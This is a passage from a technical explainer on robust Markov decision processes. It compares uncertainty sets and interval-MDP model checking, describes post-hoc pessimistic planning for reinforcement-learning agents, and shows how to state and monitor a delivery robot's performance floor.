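With the s-rectangular set, robust planning raises the floor by 7.18 and lowers nominal return by 10.44. With the factor-based set, it raises the floor by only 0.93 and lowers nominal return by 7.08. A designer who thought the factor-based set described the uncertainty better might well keep the nominal policy.

The floor of 38.69 applies to the s-rectangular set and the floor of 36.56 to the factor-based set, so the higher floor is not necessarily the better guarantee. Neither set contains the other. The nominal policy has a lower worst case over the s-rectangular set than over the factor-based set, so the s-rectangular set must include an environment that the factor-based set lacks. If the s-rectangular set contained the whole factor-based set, the policy with a floor of 38.69 would have at least that floor over the factor-based set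 too, but the best possible floor there is 36.56. Goyal and Grand-Clement describe the factor-based set as less conservative, which is true for the nominal policy here, but a floor over their s-rectangular set doesn't cover the factor-based set.

The sets differ in how they limit the total deviation. In the s-rectangular set, all three doses share one budget per state, so their absolute changes sum to at most 4.24 × 0.09. In the factor-based set, each factor has its own budget of 2.45 × 0.09. An s-rectangular adversary can use most of its budget on the dose that the doctor prescribes, but a doctor who randomises between doses forces it to divide the budget. The delivery robot gained from randomising in the same way when a work crew could block only one road. But there is no obvious medical reason why a large error about one dose should rule out a large error about another. If the shared budget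 is only a mathematical convenience, the designer can't rely on any part of the floor that comes from it.

Linking the states to each other doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the factor-based one would have the same best floor. This follows from a later theorem by Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, which applies because the reward depends only on the patient's state and the dose.

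Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested both robust policies on 10,000 randomly perturbed models. The policy for the factor-based set averaged 91.26 when the perturbations had a factor structure and 73.77 when they were independent. The policy for the s-rectangular set averaged 87.26 and 64.94 in the same two cases. On these averages, the factor-based policy is the better choice for a hospital that cares about typical errors.

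### Maintenance and inventory

The same paper has a maintenance example, also with assumed probabilities, in which an operator decides when to repair a machine as it wears out. With the factor-based set and a deviation of 0.09, the robust policy is identical to the nominal one and has a floor of 90.04 on a scale where its nominal return is 100. The operator would keep the same plan but learn how badly it could go. With the s-rectangular set, the robust policy differs from the nominal one. It raises the floor from 85.46 to 86.62 but lowers the nominal return by 2.19, which many operators would consider a poor trade.

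In inventory problems, the uncertain quantity is usually demand. Ou and Bi point out that a shop's stocking policy often doesn't affect demand. When it doesn't, records collected under the old policy can describe the demand a new policy will face, unlike records of a thief who watches the delivery robot's timetable. The shop still needs to record unmet demand, because a day when it sold out shows only that demand was at least as high as the stock. An uncertainty set built from sales alone would leave out the busiest days.

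### Checking a system against ranges of probabilities

An engineer who already has a controller may only want to know how it performs if the modelled probabilities are slightly wrong. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods for this. The most common model is the interval MDP, where each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability. The only other constraint is that the probabilities for each state-action pair sum to 1, so the set of possible transition probabilities is (s,a)-rectangular.

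Finding the worst probabilities for one state and action takes little more than sorting:

1. Give every possible next state its lower limit.
2. Work out how much probability is left to assign.
3. Starting with the next state that has the lowest value, raise each one to its upper limit until the remaining probability runs out.

Suppose a delivery drone crashes with probability 0.01–0.05, turns back with probability 0.10–0.30 and arrives with probability 0.60–0.90. If it turns back, it has an 80% chance of delivering the parcel later. The lower limits sum to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to assign. In the worst case, 0.04 of this goes to crashing and 0.20 to turning back, which raises both to their upper limits, and the remaining 0.05 goes to arriving. The probabilities are then 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65, so the parcel is delivered with probability at least 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.89.

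Programs called model checkers use this calculation in robust value iteration. For a fixed controller, the result is a bound that holds for every combination of probabilities within the intervals. Suilen and colleagues report that the model checkers PRISM and Storm both support basic analysis of interval MDPs, with PRISM slightly ahead. They also report that newer tools such as IntervalMDP.jl are appearing. In 2024 they still listed discounted returns and L1 sets among features that tools should add. A user can get a discounted return from an undiscounted tool by multiplying every interval by γ and adding an end state that the process enters with probability 1 − γ at each step.

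Intervals that start at zero need care when the question is whether the system ever reaches some state. A stuck robot that frees itself with probability 0.001 per step is certain to get free eventually, but if the probability is exactly 0, it never does. Lowering the interval's lower limit from 0.001 to 0 therefore drops the worst-case probability that the robot ever gets free from 1 to 0. To avoid such jumps, the standard methods assume that every possible transition has a lower limit above zero. Intervals estimated from data often break this assumption, because a transition that never occurred in the sample has a lower limit of 0. Suilen and colleagues cite methods that don't require it.

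Engineers can also use intervals to simplify a system that is too large or has continuous states. They group similar states and make the intervals wide enough to cover the differences within each group. If they do this correctly, a guarantee for the smaller model also holds for the original system.

Sometimes an engineer has data on how often different environments occur. The survey gives the example of a drone operator who has historical weather records and wants to know the probability of a safe flight on a random day. Methods for this problem can guarantee a result on, say, 99% of days rather than on the worst possible day. The answer depends on whether the operator can check the weather before choosing a policy or must use one policy for all weather. The survey does not describe a real deployment of this example.

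### Adding caution to an agent after training

Training against adversarial forces changes how a robot learns. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the training unchanged. Their method adds caution when the agent acts, so a designer can choose how much caution to add after training has finished. It needs an agent that has learned several models of its environment along with its policy. At each step, the agent does the following:

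1. It uses its learned models to predict what would happen over the next few steps under different actions.
2. After each predicted step, it shifts the predicted state, within a fixed distance, in the direction that lowers its own estimate of future reward.
3. It cuts a prediction short if the learned models disagree too much.
4. It takes the action that does best under these pessimistic predictions.

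The tests used two simulated robots, a jointed arm called Reacher and the one-legged Hopper, with changes to quantities such as mass, friction and damping. In every reported case, the method reduced the loss of performance under these changes. On Reacher, planning ahead gave a large part of the improvement even without the pessimistic shifts. Without the third step, the Reacher agent did worse than if it had just followed its trained policy, apparently because it relied on predictions in situations that its models hadn't learned. The distance in the second step needs tuning. On Hopper, a range of distances up to 0.075 worked well, but performance declined at 0.12.

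Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. The agent's estimate of future reward comes from training in the nominal environment. If the agent looks one step ahead, it plans for one bad transition and then nominal conditions, whereas a robust MDP allows a bad transition at every step. Looking further ahead adds more bad transitions, but the adversary still uses the nominal estimate to choose them, so the result needn't approach the true worst case. The learned models may also be wrong.

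### Writing a guarantee down

An operator should state a floor together with everything it depends on. Suppose the delivery robot has made 200 trips by the long route and failed on 4 of them. Its operator could write:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Policy | Always take the long route; controller version 1.3, with learning switched off |
| Start | One parcel, leaving from the main depot |
| Perturbation family | Each trip fails with probability at most 0.05, whatever happened on earlier trips; the short route may be in any condition |
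| Reward | 6 for a delivery, −20 for a failure |
| Floor | An expected return of at least 4.7 per delivery |
| Confidence | 95%, from 4 failures in 200 independent trips, a number fixed in advance |
| Limit on harm | At most one collision with a person per 10,000 trips, with separate evidence |
| Monitoring | Count failures in each block of 100 trips; raise an alarm at the eleventh |
| Fallback | Stay in the depot until someone has found the cause |

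With 4 failures in 200 trips, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 4.5%, just below the stated 5%. This supports the 5% figure only if later trips are like those 200.

If a developer adds a planner like the one Herremans and colleagues propose, the version number has to change and the operator has to recalculate the floor, even though nobody has retrained the robot's network.

The limit on harm needs much more evidence than the floor on return. To show with 95% confidence that the robot hits a person on at most one trip in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 trips without a collision. It is more practical to base that part of the statement on a low speed limit and an emergency stop that engineers can test separately.

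### Noticing when the guarantee no longer applies

Suppose building work starts along the long route and its failure probability rises to 0.15. The expected return falls to

6 − 26 × 0.15 = 2.1,

which is well below the floor of 4.7, because 0.15 is outside the family. The robot carries on as before, and the operator will find out only by watching for such changes. The table shows how well the alarm in the statement works.

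| Failure probability | Expected return | Chance of an alarm within 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.48 | below 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 4.7 | 1% |
| 0.06 | 4.44 | 4% |
| 0.10 | 3.4 | 42% |
| 0.15 | 2.1 | 90% |

At a failure probability of 0.15, the eleventh failure comes after about 73 trips on average, and the expected return of each trip is 2.6 below the floor. The alarm will usually take a long time to detect a rise to 0.06, though the shortfall is then only 0.26 per trip. A lower alarm level would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms. The operator can also watch for earlier signs, such as road-closure notices or longer travel times. The limit on harm needs separate monitoring, because a count of failed deliveries may not include collisions.

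The fallback has to work in the conditions that made the guarantee fail. The short route has a floor of 4 if it fails at most 20% of the time, but if ice is causing the failures, the ice may affect both routes. Staying in the depot still earns 0, which gives up 2.1 per trip if the failure probability stays at 0.15. On return alone, staying is the better choice only if that probability is above 0.23. The operator accepts the loss for a short time because nobody yet knows why the failures have increased or whether they will get worse.

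Once someone finds the cause, the operator can write a new statement. If the long route may now fail up to 15% of the time and there is good evidence that the short route still fails at most 20% of the time, the robust policy is to take the short route, with a floor of 4.
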